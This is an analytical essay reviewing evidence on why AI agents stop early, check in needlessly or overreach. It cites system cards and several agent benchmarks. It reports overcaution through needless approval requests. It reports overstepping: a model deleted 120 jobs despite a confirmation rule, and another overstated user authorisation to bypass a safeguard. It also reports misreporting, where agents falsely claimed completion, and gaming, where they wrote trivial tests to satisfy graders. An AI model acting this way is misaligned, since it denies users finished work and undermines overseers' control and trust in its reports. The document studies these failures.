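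The pattern weakened with Claude Opus 5 in July. Reckless tool use fell significantly again, but the main themes Anthropic lists from pilot users do not include hesitation or needless questions. Some external users reported that the model did less than they asked, either investigating too little or not fully completing its instructions. Training an agent to ask before acting does not obviously cause this kind of partial handback.

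Anthropic's prompting guide for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, describes the needless questions, while the system card's summary focuses more on overreach. Anthropic reports there that the model ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models, but that in rare cases it overstated what the user had authorised in order to get around a safeguard.

Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2, released on November 9, sometimes stops early on long tasks. It may list the unfinished work, offer to continue, or give up at a routine problem such as a timeout. An offer to continue could be excess caution, but a timeout poses no risk that a person needs to approve. These stops are also more common at low and medium effort, which safety training does not obviously explain unless a model that reasons less is worse at working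 out what the user has already authorised.

Anthropic gives one remedy for turns that end too soon in Fable 5.2 and another, under the heading "Keep caution from piling up", for agents that ask for unneeded approvals or hold back routine work. The heading suggests that caution can build up as an agent works. OpenAI found something similar with GPT-5.6, where repeated rules such as "ask first" led the model to seek approval for safe steps. Models can evidently apply a prompted rule about asking too broadly, which makes it more plausible that they could do the same with a trained rule.

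*Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports the highest quitting rate for this family of models, citing Anthropic's system card: Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Those runs could have ended in a refusal, a question or plain quitting, so the figure alone is weak evidence about the effects of safety training.

### How often Claude Code asks

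The best data on how often agents ask questions in ordinary use come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which covered 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but the agent's own stops rose faster as complexity increased.

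Claude sorted the reasons for stopping from a sample of 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

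Requests for approval fit the safety-training view most directly, but they account for only about one stop in nine. Another 13% of stops clarify vague requests, which Anthropic says it trains its models to do. Offering a choice could reflect deference, but it could equally be a habit from conversation or a sensible response when the decision belongs to the user. Safety training isn't needed to explain stops for missing credentials, since an agent cannot log in without a password.

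The study did not measure how many of the questions were necessary. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code proposes a plan before it acts, may affect the figures. An agent with good judgment would ask more on complex tasks, but so would an overcautious one, because complex tasks usually involve more steps that look risky.

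The study also found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases. If each model's safety training had set the limit, turn length should have jumped or dropped whenever a new model arrived. Anthropic suggests several other causes, including growing trust among experienced users and more ambitious tasks. This trend in the longest turns is weak evidence about the typical turn, which lasted about 45 seconds.

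### Comparing one model with and without safety training

All these reports either compare different models or describe one model without a comparison. Opus 5 differs from Opus 4.8 in much more than its safety training, so a change in how often it hesitates could have many causes. To isolate the effect of safety training, a developer would need two versions of one model that differ only in that training. Both would attempt the same harmless tasks with the same harness, prompt and effort setting, and reviewers would sort their stops into refusals, justified questions and needless check-ins. If the version with safety training checked in more often before reversible steps the user had requested, the training would be the cause.

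No published experiment appears to have done this, although developers have the models they would need. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, with reduced harmlessness training, to test what they can do without it. The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 had a median score of 29.5 out of 32 on a simulated influence campaign to suppress votes and 28.5 on one to deepen political divisions. Fully trained versions refused to take part. This comparison shows that safety training can make a model refuse harmful work. Giving the same models the 40-file job would be a first test of whether it also causes needless check-ins.

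That test could still miss the effect, because a helpful-only model may have had the same training in asking clarifying questions as the full version. That training is a more likely source of check-ins than training to refuse requests for weapons. A better experiment would remove each part of the training separately.

Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 would not help test this view, because both are the same trained model. They differ only in the safeguards around it, which block some requests about cybersecurity and biology.

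Those safeguards could also affect stopping by changing which model responds. When they flag a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in roughly half of the coding runs in a benchmark of attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. Ordinary coding would presumably trigger the switch far less often, but a developer working on security code could encounter Opus 4.8's hesitation while apparently using Fable 5.1.

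### Agents that ask too much and also overreach

The same models that ask too often also do things nobody requested, which would be rare if safety training had simply made them too cautious.

Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes asking Fable 5 to look through a program's dependencies for the cause of an unwanted scrollbar. He left his computer, and when he returned the agent was opening browser windows and navigating to the faulty dialog, though he had not told it to use a browser. This is the same model that, by Anthropic's account, can end a turn by promising the next step without taking it. Other Claude models show a similar mixture:

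| Model | Stopping or doing too little | Doing too much |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Hesitated and asked unnecessary questions | Deleted files when the task arguably did not require it; retried failed requests after instructions not to |
| Fable 5 | Ended turns with a promise of the next step | Opened browser windows unasked |
| Opus 5 | Did less than users asked | Added fixes, refactors and tests that users had not requested |
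| Fable 5.1 | Asked questions such as "Shall I apply this?" | Overstated what the user had authorised |

One of Opus 5's test sessions is especially hard to reconcile with excess caution. A system reminder told the model that any deletion needed the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. Opus 5 quoted the reminder in its reasoning, decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was confirmation enough, and deleted 120 jobs without asking.

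An agent that asks too readily should catch nearly all the dangerous cases but also ask many needless questions. If an agent asks about harmless steps and also fails to ask about dangerous ones, its problem is that it cannot reliably tell them apart. Making it bolder would then reduce the needless questions, but it would also take more dangerous steps without asking. Safety training could still be responsible, if it taught agents to ask but did not teach them well enough when to ask.

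The more common overreach is, the more it counts against the idea that agents are simply too cautious. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts by Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 to get around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, and even a very cautious agent might make a mistake that rarely. The unrequested fixes are stronger evidence because Anthropic found them often when it reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes for Opus 5. In one episode, a user had asked only for an explanation of some code. The model noticed a bug, considered asking whether to fix it, then fixed it and added six tests. It told the user about the changes and offered to undo them. The episode earned no reward.

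By November, Anthropic was advising developers about the reverse problem in Fable 5.2, which, as a coding agent, reports nearby problems without fixing them. Training against unrequested fixes could have gone too far and caused this, much as the safety-training view would predict. But Anthropic does not say that it trained Fable 5.2 this way, and Opus and Fable are separate model lines.

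## The view that agents stop because the task is beyond them

On the ability view, agents often stop because they cannot do the rest of the job, whereas explanations based on habits from training assume that they can. An agent that has lost track of its task list, cannot find the next step or wrongly concludes that it has succeeded will end its turn, however strongly it was trained to continue. Instructing it to persist would only keep it working longer without progress.

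If this view is correct, some of what users call laziness is not premature stopping, because premature stopping covers only work the agent could have done. An agent that cannot understand how the last 28 files use a function is right to stop at file 12, as long as it says so.

The view predicts that agents will stop early more often as tasks get longer or harder. It also predicts that help with the substance of the task, such as a list of the steps, will reduce early stops and that encouragement will not.

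### How small errors compound

The simplest argument for this view is that small error rates compound over long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the job. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. With p = 99%, the agent completes a 100-step job 37% of the time and a 500-step job 0.7% of the time. It would do well on short tasks and fail at most long ones, even if it were equally willing to work on both.

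Real agents can notice mistakes and repair them. If the agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, its chance of success becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ.

With p = 99% and r = 90%, it completes 61% of 500-step jobs, so success on long work depends heavily on repair.

The argument that errors compound explains why long jobs fail, but not why agents stop early. An agent that makes an unnoticed mistake at step 40 may carry on to step 500 and hand in a complete but wrong result. A mistake causes early stopping only if it leaves the agent stuck or hides the work that remains. The argument also implies that an agent should do about as well on the early part of a long job as on a short job, since it has had no more chances to go wrong.

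### Early stopping as the workload grows

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, tested what happens when a job gets longer. Their benchmark simulates seven kinds of business work, including logistics, finance and document publishing. A generator builds each task by linking reusable procedures, so that one activity needs the output of another. The agent can read instructions for each procedure and run the scripts that come with some of them.

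Before any agent attempts a task, a rule-based program completes it with the same tools, which proves that the task is possible. The size of a task is the number of tokens in the program's tool calls and their results. Tasks fall into five size bands, the smallest up to 64K tokens and the largest 512K to 1M. The smallest logistics tasks require 16 bookings, and the largest require 224 to 320.

The size of the task also sets the agent's allowance of tool calls:

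allowance = R + 0.5 × A, rounded up,

where R is the number of calls the program made and A is the number that carried out business operations, as opposed to looking things up. If the program made 1,000 calls, 800 of them operations, the agent may make 1,400. Successful agents typically used only 8% to 12% more calls than the program, so the allowance was generous.

An agent could not end a task by accident. The instructions stated that a final answer ends the entire task and "is not a progress update". When an agent submitted one, the harness prompted it to confirm by submitting again. A stray "Next, I'll update the remaining pages" would not have ended a run, though it would in an ordinary harness.

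Five models, all at a medium reasoning setting, attempted 210 tasks in each band. The table shows the average share of each task's goals, such as bookings or pages, that the agents completed. It also shows the share of runs in which an agent submitted a failed final answer with less than a quarter of its goals done and more than half its allowance unused.

| Size of task | Goals completed | Such stops, as a share of failed final answers | Such stops, as a share of all runs |
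|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 90.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 128K | 80.0% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 256K | 71.0% | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| 512K | 57.5% | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| 1M | 46.8% | 54.0% | 36.3% |

The 54.0% figure leaves out successful runs and runs that ended in other ways. Even among all runs at the largest size, more than a third ended like this. The result does not depend much on the cutoff. The share of failed final answers at the largest size is 58.9% with a cutoff of 40% unused allowance and 47.5% with a cutoff of 60%.

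Agents rarely ran out of calls. Of the 2,826 failed runs across all sizes, 2,558 ended with a final answer and 169 used up the call allowance.

### Three models that fail differently

The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6. A task counts as a full success only if the agent met every requirement.

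| Model | Goals completed, 64K | Goals completed, 1M | Full success, 64K | Full success, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% | 78.6% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% | 90.0% | 52.4% |

Gemini often ended its long runs very early. Among its failed final answers at the largest size, the median run had completed 1.2% of its goals with 96.1% of its allowance left. Judging by its completion rates in the logistics tasks, it made about 15 of 16 bookings at the smallest size, about 37 of 65 at 256K, fewer than three of about 130 at 512K, and about one of 270 at the largest size.

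Compounding errors cannot easily explain why a model makes 37 bookings when a job needs 65 but only one when it needs 270. Each booking may be harder in the larger tasks, which have longer routes and more bookings competing for the same capacity. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse than Gemini on the smallest logistics tasks, completed 38.1% of the bookings at 512K, while Gemini completed 2.0%. Gemini may have been unable to plan such a large job, or the job's size may have made it more likely to give up.

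GPT-5.6 Sol's performance declined more gradually. When it submitted a final answer that failed at the largest size, it had completed a median of 17.1% of the goals and had a median of 53.9% of its allowance left. In one document task, it completed 11 of 81 pages with 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls, submitted a final answer and confirmed it when the harness asked, much like the agent that stops after 12 of 40 files. Page 12 was probably not too hard for it, since the procedure is much the same for every page and it completed 40.6% of the pages on average in document tasks of that size. It also did far better on a sample of the finance tasks in a different harness, so its score here is not a fixed measure of its ability.

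Grok's results are the best evidence that long tasks do not in themselves make agents stop. It completed every document task at every size. One of its successful logistics runs took 3,571 tool attempts, 170 of which produced errors. At that error rate, an agent that could not recover from errors would have had almost no chance of finishing.

Even Grok failed every research and factory task at the largest size. Its success rate on research tasks was 96.7% at the smallest size. If its chance of a fatal mistake per unit of work had stayed the same, it would still have completed about 58% of tasks 16 times as long, but it completed none of the 30. The research tasks require the agent to combine evidence from earlier rounds, so a longer task probably has harder later steps as well as more steps. Liu and colleagues distinguish the amount of work in a task from the difficulty of each decision, and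 the ability view is much stronger for difficult decisions than for a long series of similar pages.

### Failing to find the next step

An agent may be able to do every step of a job and still not work out what the steps are. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) studies this with 47 simulated cases built from the real records of patient advocates, who help patients get care. In one case, a woman's walker has broken beyond repair. The agent must find out who can prescribe a new one, which insurer pays and who will deliver it. It must also get her consent before contacting anyone else about her.

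Fourteen models attempted each case three times, with a limit of 150 actions. After every action, the software gave the agent an updated file of the facts it had found, the people it could contact and the actions it had left. Losing track of earlier findings should therefore have had little effect on the results.

Agents failed to reach all the required outcomes in 1,053 of the 1,974 runs. The agent closed the case with work still open in 744 of those (71%) and reached the action limit in only 219. Only 3% of the agents that closed a case early had carried out no operations. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the limit, while Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs.

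Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that agents fail to finish mainly because they don't find a working sequence of steps. To test this, they put one in the prompt for two models. Gemini 3.7 Flash then reached all the required outcomes in 97.2% of its runs, up from 38.3%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 97.9%, up from 52.5%. On a stricter measure, which also requires proper consent and evidence for each action, Gemini rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and Muse Spark from 44.0% to 97.2%.

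In the walker case, the brief included the instruction "Do not stop at finding equipment or starting a request", but none of the 42 runs reached all the required outcomes. One safe route takes 27 operations. With the route in its prompt, Muse Spark completed all 47 cases, including this one, in one of its three rounds. The ability view predicts this difference, because an instruction to continue does not tell an agent whom to call.

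The experiment can also be read another way. A route shows an agent what remains as well as what to do next. An agent at step 15 of 27 can see that it has not finished, so it doesn't have to judge for itself when the job is done. Such a list would also help a model that tends to stop too soon. The researchers did not try giving the agents the required outcomes without the steps, which would have helped to separate these effects.

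The unfinished work is similarly ambiguous. Of the 834 incomplete runs that ended before the action limit, 688 (82%) still lacked some fact, document or status report. In this simulation, every fact the agent needs is available from at least one party, and getting it may take only one more question. The missing information could therefore mean either that the agent did not know whom to ask or that it did not bother to ask.

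Other results give the view weaker support. Across the 47 cases, agents succeeded less often when the working routes were longer (rank correlation −0.69), as the compounding argument predicts. Removing delays, deadlines and misleading contacts barely changed how often Muse Spark reached all the outcomes and made Gemini slightly worse, so these obstacles were not what stopped the agents.

Knowing the target also helped in a very different kind of work. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to build 104 complete Python libraries, each from an empty folder and a long written specification, with no limit on the number of passes through the agent loop. It then ran the original projects' tests, which the agents could not see, on the results. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, passed 40.2% of the tests on average. When the agent could see the tests, it passed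 59.4%, and the number of fully correct libraries rose from 3 to 18. The remaining failures are good evidence of limited ability, because the agent could check for itself what was still wrong.

### Wrongly concluding that the work is done

An agent that overrates its own work will also stop early and falsely claim to have finished. In the patient cases, reviewers read the agents' closing summaries without knowing the results. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes. Claude Opus 5 was right in 88% of such claims and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 in 30%, which suggests that judging completion is partly a matter of ability. The reviewers agreed only moderately before others settled their differences, so the exact figures are uncertain.

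Ding and colleagues measured two ways an agent can leave a library unfinished. In an early termination, the agent declared the task finished within 100 passes, using the tool for that purpose. In a non-finish, the agent never used that tool, because it stopped to wait for the user or the session timed out.

| Model | Early termination | Non-finish | Average passes | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
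| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 181 | 37.0% |

The researchers attribute Qwen's early terminations to overconfidence, suggesting that the model concluded from its own reasoning that the code worked and so ran too few tests to find out. They did not test this explanation. The 100-pass threshold is crude, since a quarter of the libraries had at most 1,500 lines and an agent might properly finish one in fewer passes. But Qwen passed only 13.8% of the tests, so it was clearly not finishing many libraries.

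GPT-5's result doesn't fit the ability view well. It tended to set up part of the library and then ask whether to proceed, a needless check-in that looks much more like a habit from chat than a sign that the task was beyond it. It scored almost as well as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 with 34 tool calls per task against Kimi's 126, and it might well have scored higher if it had kept going.

Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, almost never stopped early, yet it still failed 63% of the tests. The researchers also tested different caps on the number of passes for its successor, Sonnet 4.5. Scores rose as the cap went from 50 to 200 and hardly improved after that. A model that already persists may gain little from working longer. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave quite differently, though the SkillHorizon results show that early stopping still happens.

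Some evidence comes from agents that identify faults in their own work. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied 800 runs in which agents attempted a whole research project, from the idea to the written report. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted 100 tasks, most of them open questions from published papers whose findings the agents could not see. Human experts listed 45 kinds of failure, and an AI judge searched each run's logs, code and report for them.

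In 82.5% of the runs, the agent found a critical problem while reviewing its own work but still reported its conclusion unchanged, which was the most common failure. Stopping early is a separate category. Together with two related failures, fixating on small improvements and sticking with a failed approach, it made up only about 3% of the failures the judge recorded. The researchers are less confident in this group of labels than in others because human experts had more trouble agreeing on them.

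An agent that has written down a flaw in its work does not mistakenly believe the work is sound. In one run, the agent's baseline, the simpler method it was using for comparison, had a fault that a one-line change would have fixed. The agent diagnosed the fault, left it in place and opened its abstract with a claim that depended on it.

In another run, the agent's score was its average across six problems. A score of −12.1 on one problem pulled the average down to −2.03. The agent identified this problem as the main cause of the low average, made one attempt at it and decided that the data were too limited. It then spent its remaining effort on a problem where it already beat the reference score, which raised the average only to −1.96. The bad problem may have been beyond the agent, but one attempt was not enough to tell.

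Fei and colleagues attribute most of these failures to a missing "metacognitive loop", the ability to check results, revise them and question the method. They place the deficit in the models because the same failures recur across all eight combinations of model and harness, but their design cannot establish this, since no model ran in more than one harness. They also write that agents already have the abilities needed to catch an unsupported claim, and only need to be required to compare the report with the files. If that is right, the agents can check their work but don't act on what they find, and "beyond them" describes the problem poorly.

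### What the unused allowance shows

An agent that stops with half its budget left did not stop because it ran out, but more steps still might not have led to success. The agent may have been stuck, or it may have damaged the work in a way that further calls could not repair.

A comparison by Liu and colleagues seems to support this possibility. They took runs in which an agent had already had some operation rejected, and compared the results at the program's own number of calls with the results at the full allowance. The extra calls raised the share of goals completed from 61.0% to 88.6% at the smallest size, but only from 51.2% to 56.9% at the largest. However, the researchers cut off recorded runs at different points rather than running the agents again with more calls, so a run that had already ended could gain nothing from a later cutoff. The small gain at the largest size therefore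 partly reflects the early stops.

Their data on retries are more informative. After an agent failed a check on a goal, it could correct its work and try again. At the largest size, 27.0% of such goals had not succeeded within seven further checks: 2.3% had failed all seven, and 24.7% had received fewer than seven by the end of the run. At the smallest size, 1.7% had failed all seven and 10.4% had received fewer. Agents seldom used all seven checks, and they abandoned many more goals on long tasks. Some of those goals may have been impossible, particularly where an earlier mistake had blocked them, but the agents had not tried enough times to establish that.

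Claude Fable 5's recovery after a one-word "continue" also counts against inability, though less than it first appears. An agent that wrongly thinks it has finished can infer from the word that work remains. The ability view can therefore explain some successful reminders, as long as the agent had trouble judging whether the work was complete, not doing it.

Researchers could test this view more directly by resuming stopped runs from their saved state. In SkillHorizon, bookings, pages and other results persist outside the conversation, so they could give a half-finished job to a fresh copy of the same model and, separately, to a model such as Grok 4.6 that often completes long jobs. If the fresh copy finished, the first agent had stopped short of work its model could do. If only the stronger model finished, that would support the view that the task was beyond the first agent. If neither finished,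 errors might have ruined the job before the agent stopped.

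## The view that agents stop because their context is filling up

On the context-pressure view, agents stop because they have used, or seem to have used, most of their context window. They hand back what they have, suggest a new session, or trim the work so that they finish before the window is full. A fresh copy of the model might then finish a job that the first copy abandoned, because the fresh copy starts with an empty window.

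An agent under context pressure stops because it expects to run out of room, even though it still has the list of remaining files. This differs from "context rot", which Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* describes as a loss of accuracy and recall as text accumulates. An agent with context rot might be unable to keep track of the last 28 files.

### How training could teach a model to wrap up

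A full context window ends the run if nothing compacts the history. Anthropic's API rejects a prompt that is longer than the window and cuts off a response that reaches the limit. During reinforcement learning, an episode that ends this way usually leaves the job unfinished and scores badly. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, models run out of context more often as they become more capable, because their attempts at agent tasks use more of the window.

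Suppose a finished job scores 1, a tidy partial result scores 0.6 and an episode cut off at the context limit scores 0. If the chance of being cut off is h, carrying on scores 1 − h on average, so wrapping up is better whenever h is above 40%. Now suppose a model has plenty of context left half the time (h = 5%) and very little the other half (h = 95%), but cannot tell which. Its average risk is 50%, so it learns to wrap up every time, even when it has a 95% chance of finishing. A model that knows how much context is left can carry on in the first case and wrap up in the second, which raises its average score from 0.6 to 0.775.

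The lesson can then be wrong in use. Suppose each of the 40 files takes 5,000 tokens to read and edit, and the window holds 200,000. After 12 files, an agent has 140,000 tokens left, which is just enough for the other 28 files but leaves no room for its final report. Unless its context can be compacted, it should cut the job down or hand it over. If compaction is available, the agent can finish, but a model that learned from episodes with a hard limit may still wrap up early.

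### Context anxiety in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The first widely discussed case came in September 2025, when Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, for Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its announcement, Cognition wrote that the model behaved so differently from earlier ones that the company had to rethink how Devin was built. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, wrote that two of the differences were that the model was aware of its context length and summarised aggressively near the end, and that it wrote its thoughts and observations into files.

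*The model that learned to worry*, by fischerafael, reports that a model took shortcuts and wrapped up tasks too soon when it believed it was near the end of its context window. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though its estimates were very precise. People began to call this "context anxiety", a label that describes the behaviour and implies nothing about feelings.

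Cognition worked around this by switching on a test version of the model with a 1-million-token window while keeping actual use below 200,000 tokens. The agent worked with the same amount of text but appeared to have far more room. If context rot had caused the shortcuts, this should have made no difference, so the fix suggests that the model was responding to the apparent limit rather than the amount of text. The evidence is one company's experience without published figures, and the test version may have differed in other ways.

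The wrong estimates are odd, because Anthropic's API provided Sonnet 4.5 with exact figures. The API gave the size of the window at the start and added a line such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining" after each tool call. Perhaps the model did not rely on these lines, since a language model can produce a precise number without having read it anywhere.

### Exact counts in Claude Haiku 4.5

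Anthropic calls this tracking "context awareness". In late 2025, it told developers in *What's new in Claude 4.5* that context awareness "helps prevent premature task abandonment" in Sonnet 4.5, the model that Cognition had found abandoning tasks early.

Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 with precise information about how much of the context window it had used. According to the system card, published in October 2025, the model learned when and how to wrap up as the limit approached, and to reason more persistently when the limit was further away. This suggests how awareness might help, and it matches the argument from scores, that a model no longer has to be cautious everywhere if it knows its position. By contrast, the small models that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained under token caps learned to keep their outputs short and continued to do so after the cap was removed.

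The result supports the idea that exact knowledge of context use helps, but it does not show how much, because Anthropic gave no figures and did not separate the effect of this training from that of the other measures that limited laziness. The training also deliberately taught the model to wrap up near the context limit.

In its October 2025 prompting guide for Claude 4 models, Anthropic warns that Claude may try to wrap up work as it approaches its context limit. If the harness compacts the conversation or lets Claude save notes to files, Anthropic suggests telling Claude so. The sample prompt explains that compaction will let the model continue indefinitely, so it should "not stop tasks early due to token budget concerns". It also tells the model to save its progress before the context window refreshes.

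### Countdowns and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 occasionally offers to stop in very long sessions, and that the most common trigger is a harness showing a countdown of remaining tokens. By June 2026, Anthropic was advising developers to leave such counts out where possible. Where a harness must show them, Anthropic recommended adding a reassurance that begins "You have ample context remaining" and tells the model not to stop, summarise or suggest a new session because of context limits.

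Anthropic gives no rates, and harnesses that show countdowns may also run the longest sessions, so session length could explain some of the link between countdowns and offers to stop. But the company is describing its own model and advises removing the count, which suggests that it saw the model offer to stop less often without one.

The 2025 prompt explains what will happen when the context window fills, while the newer one reassures the agent that there is plenty of room. In a harness without compaction, that reassurance eventually becomes false, and an agent that relies on it could be cut off with half-finished edits and no notes.

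### Compaction and fresh contexts

Harnesses can also change what happens when the window fills. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic's Prithvi Rajasekaran defined context anxiety as agents wrapping up work prematurely near "what they believe is their context limit". He compared compaction, which keeps the same agent going, with a context reset, which starts a new agent with an empty window and a written handoff of the work's state and next steps.

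With Sonnet 4.5, compaction alone was not enough. According to Rajasekaran, it keeps continuity but does not give the agent a clean slate, so the anxiety can persist. Resets worked better, but they added complexity, token use and delay. Anything the handoff omits is also lost unless the new agent can find it elsewhere. Anthropic's 2025 guide recommends having a new agent read a progress file, the list of tests and the record of past code changes. In the 40-file job, the new agent could see from that record which 12 files were done.

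The success of resets is weaker evidence for context pressure than it seems. A new agent's window fills up too, so the new agent could also start wrapping up early. But Rajasekaran's earlier harness gave the agent one feature at a time and started a new session after each. A session that wrapped up early would lose little, because another would take over. Resets may have made early stopping harmless without preventing it. They also help with loss of coherence, a separate problem that Rajasekaran describes.

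The problem largely went away with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when the same harness ran with this newer model, the behaviour was gone and the resets "had become dead weight". Rajasekaran dropped them and ran one continuous session with automatic compaction. Because the harness stayed the same, the comparison is fairly clean, and it shows that a limited window does not inevitably cause context anxiety. Anthropic does not say which change to the model removed it.

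### Why a count helped one model and hurt another

Anthropic's reports on Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5 seem to conflict, since an exact count apparently made Haiku 4.5 more persistent and Fable 5 more likely to stop. Two other models complicate the comparison.

| Model | Count of tokens | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Supplied by the API | Wrapped up early near the limit |
| Haiku 4.5 | Supplied by the API, with training on exact usage | Less laziness, along with other measures |
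| Opus 4.5 | Supplied by the API, according to the 2025 documentation | Early wrapping-up largely gone |
| Fable 5 | None from the API, but some harnesses show one | Occasional offers to stop, most often with a countdown |

The documentation has changed, which makes the Opus 4.5 entry less certain. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Context windows* also listed Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 as receiving counts. By November, it stated that only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive them. Developers can still set an explicit budget for some newer models.

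Training could explain the difference. Haiku 4.5 was trained with exact counts, so it could learn how much work fits into a given amount of context. Fable 5 gets no counts from the API, so a countdown in a harness may be unfamiliar, and the model may treat any mention of a limit as a warning. Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it received the same kind of count as Haiku 4.5 and still wrapped up early, though it is unclear whether it had the same training.

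A simpler explanation is that a count has opposite effects depending on how far away the limit is. Anthropic describes Haiku 4.5 as becoming more persistent when the limit was far away and Fable 5 as offering to stop in very long sessions, and a single model could do both. This explanation also fits Cognition's workaround, which moved the apparent limit further away.

The effect also depends on what happens when the count of remaining tokens reaches zero. In a training episode without compaction, the work ends there, so it makes sense to wrap up as the count gets low. In a harness that compacts, the context is summarized and the work continues. A model that learned to treat zero as the end will wrap up too early in such a harness, unless its instructions explain the difference.

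Researchers could separate these explanations by saving a session at 150,000 tokens and resuming copies of it that are told they have 50,000 tokens left, told they have 850,000 left, or given no count. If the text and the compaction are the same in every copy, any difference in stopping would come from the number. Telling some copies about compaction would then test whether it matters what an agent expects to happen when the count reaches zero.

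### Stopping before any compaction

In the *SkillHorizon* benchmark, agents left more work unfinished as business tasks grew longer. The benchmark also recorded when compaction occurred. Its harness could handle inputs of up to 480,000 tokens but began compacting at an estimated 200,000. The summaries were meant to keep the goal, the work done, the errors and the remaining obligations. The main instruction published by Liu and colleagues mentions neither a token limit nor compaction, though agents were given their tool-call limit.

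A full context window cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after 11 of 81 pages. The run ended before any compaction. If its calls were about as long as those of the program that completed the same task, the agent had used very roughly 65,000 to 155,000 tokens, at most a third of what the harness could handle.

Many other runs also ended before their first compaction. Liu and colleagues compared runs with and without compaction, giving equal weight to each combination of business area, task size and model that had both kinds:

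| | Runs | Goals completed | Full success | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 1,116 | 37.0% | 23.4% | 303 |
| At least one compaction | 1,734 | 71.3% | 41.1% | 1,159 |

The table shows that much of the unfinished work came from agents that had never filled their windows to the compaction threshold. It does not show that compaction helps because, as Liu and colleagues point out, an agent that stops early never reaches the threshold, while one that keeps working eventually does.

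Agents also kept working after their windows had filled. Grok 4.6, the most successful model, averaged about four compactions per run, compared with 1.5 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which often quit long tasks almost immediately. Longer runs include more compactions, so the figures partly reflect persistence. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a filling window generally makes agents stop.

Compaction did make the work harder. When a summary had replaced earlier output that a step needed, the step passed its first check 77.2% of the time, compared with 84.5% when the full output was still in view. Retries narrowed the gap to about two percentage points, but the steps with summarized output needed twice as many additional checks. In the document tasks, the first-check rate fell from 87.3% to 67.6%. An agent that gives up easily could therefore stop after a compaction because it has lost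 information, even if it has no concern about the context limit.

On the same 50 finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol fully succeeded on 18% in the main harness and 84% in the Codex harness, and the number of failed final answers fell from 38 to 8. Codex manages context differently, but it also gave the model more direct tools and used a different route to the model, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from context management.

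Defenders of the context-pressure view can reply that an agent asked for 81 pages might expect the job to outgrow its context window and stop long before that happens. This would explain why early stops became more common on larger tasks, even in runs with plenty of room left, since an agent can tell the size of the job from the first message. Adding Anthropic's 2025 notice about compaction to the SkillHorizon instructions would test this reply. If agents told that their context would refresh still stopped at page 11, expecting to run out of room would be a poor explanation.

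## The view that agents stop once a grader would be satisfied

In *SkillHorizon*, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after 11 of 81 pages with most of its context window and tool calls unused. On this view, an agent may stop that early because it expects a grader to accept the work as it stands. A grader is whatever scores an agent's attempts, such as a set of tests, another model or a person.

Fu (2026), in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, describes this pattern from experience training and evaluating large agents. The agents reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy ones, and declared the task done as soon as those passed, even though the tests left out edge cases and the code did not meet the real requirement. On office work, the agents guessed roughly what the user expected and, after very few steps, returned work that barely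 met that. Fu reports that the problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable, and that its cause is still unclear.

Fu takes an example from MONA, a Google DeepMind project. An agent writes a test that checks only that a function returns an empty list when given an empty list. It then writes a function that always returns an empty list, which passes the test but is useless. In the 40-file job, the agent might write a test that loads only the 12 files it has edited, run it successfully, and report that the rename is complete.

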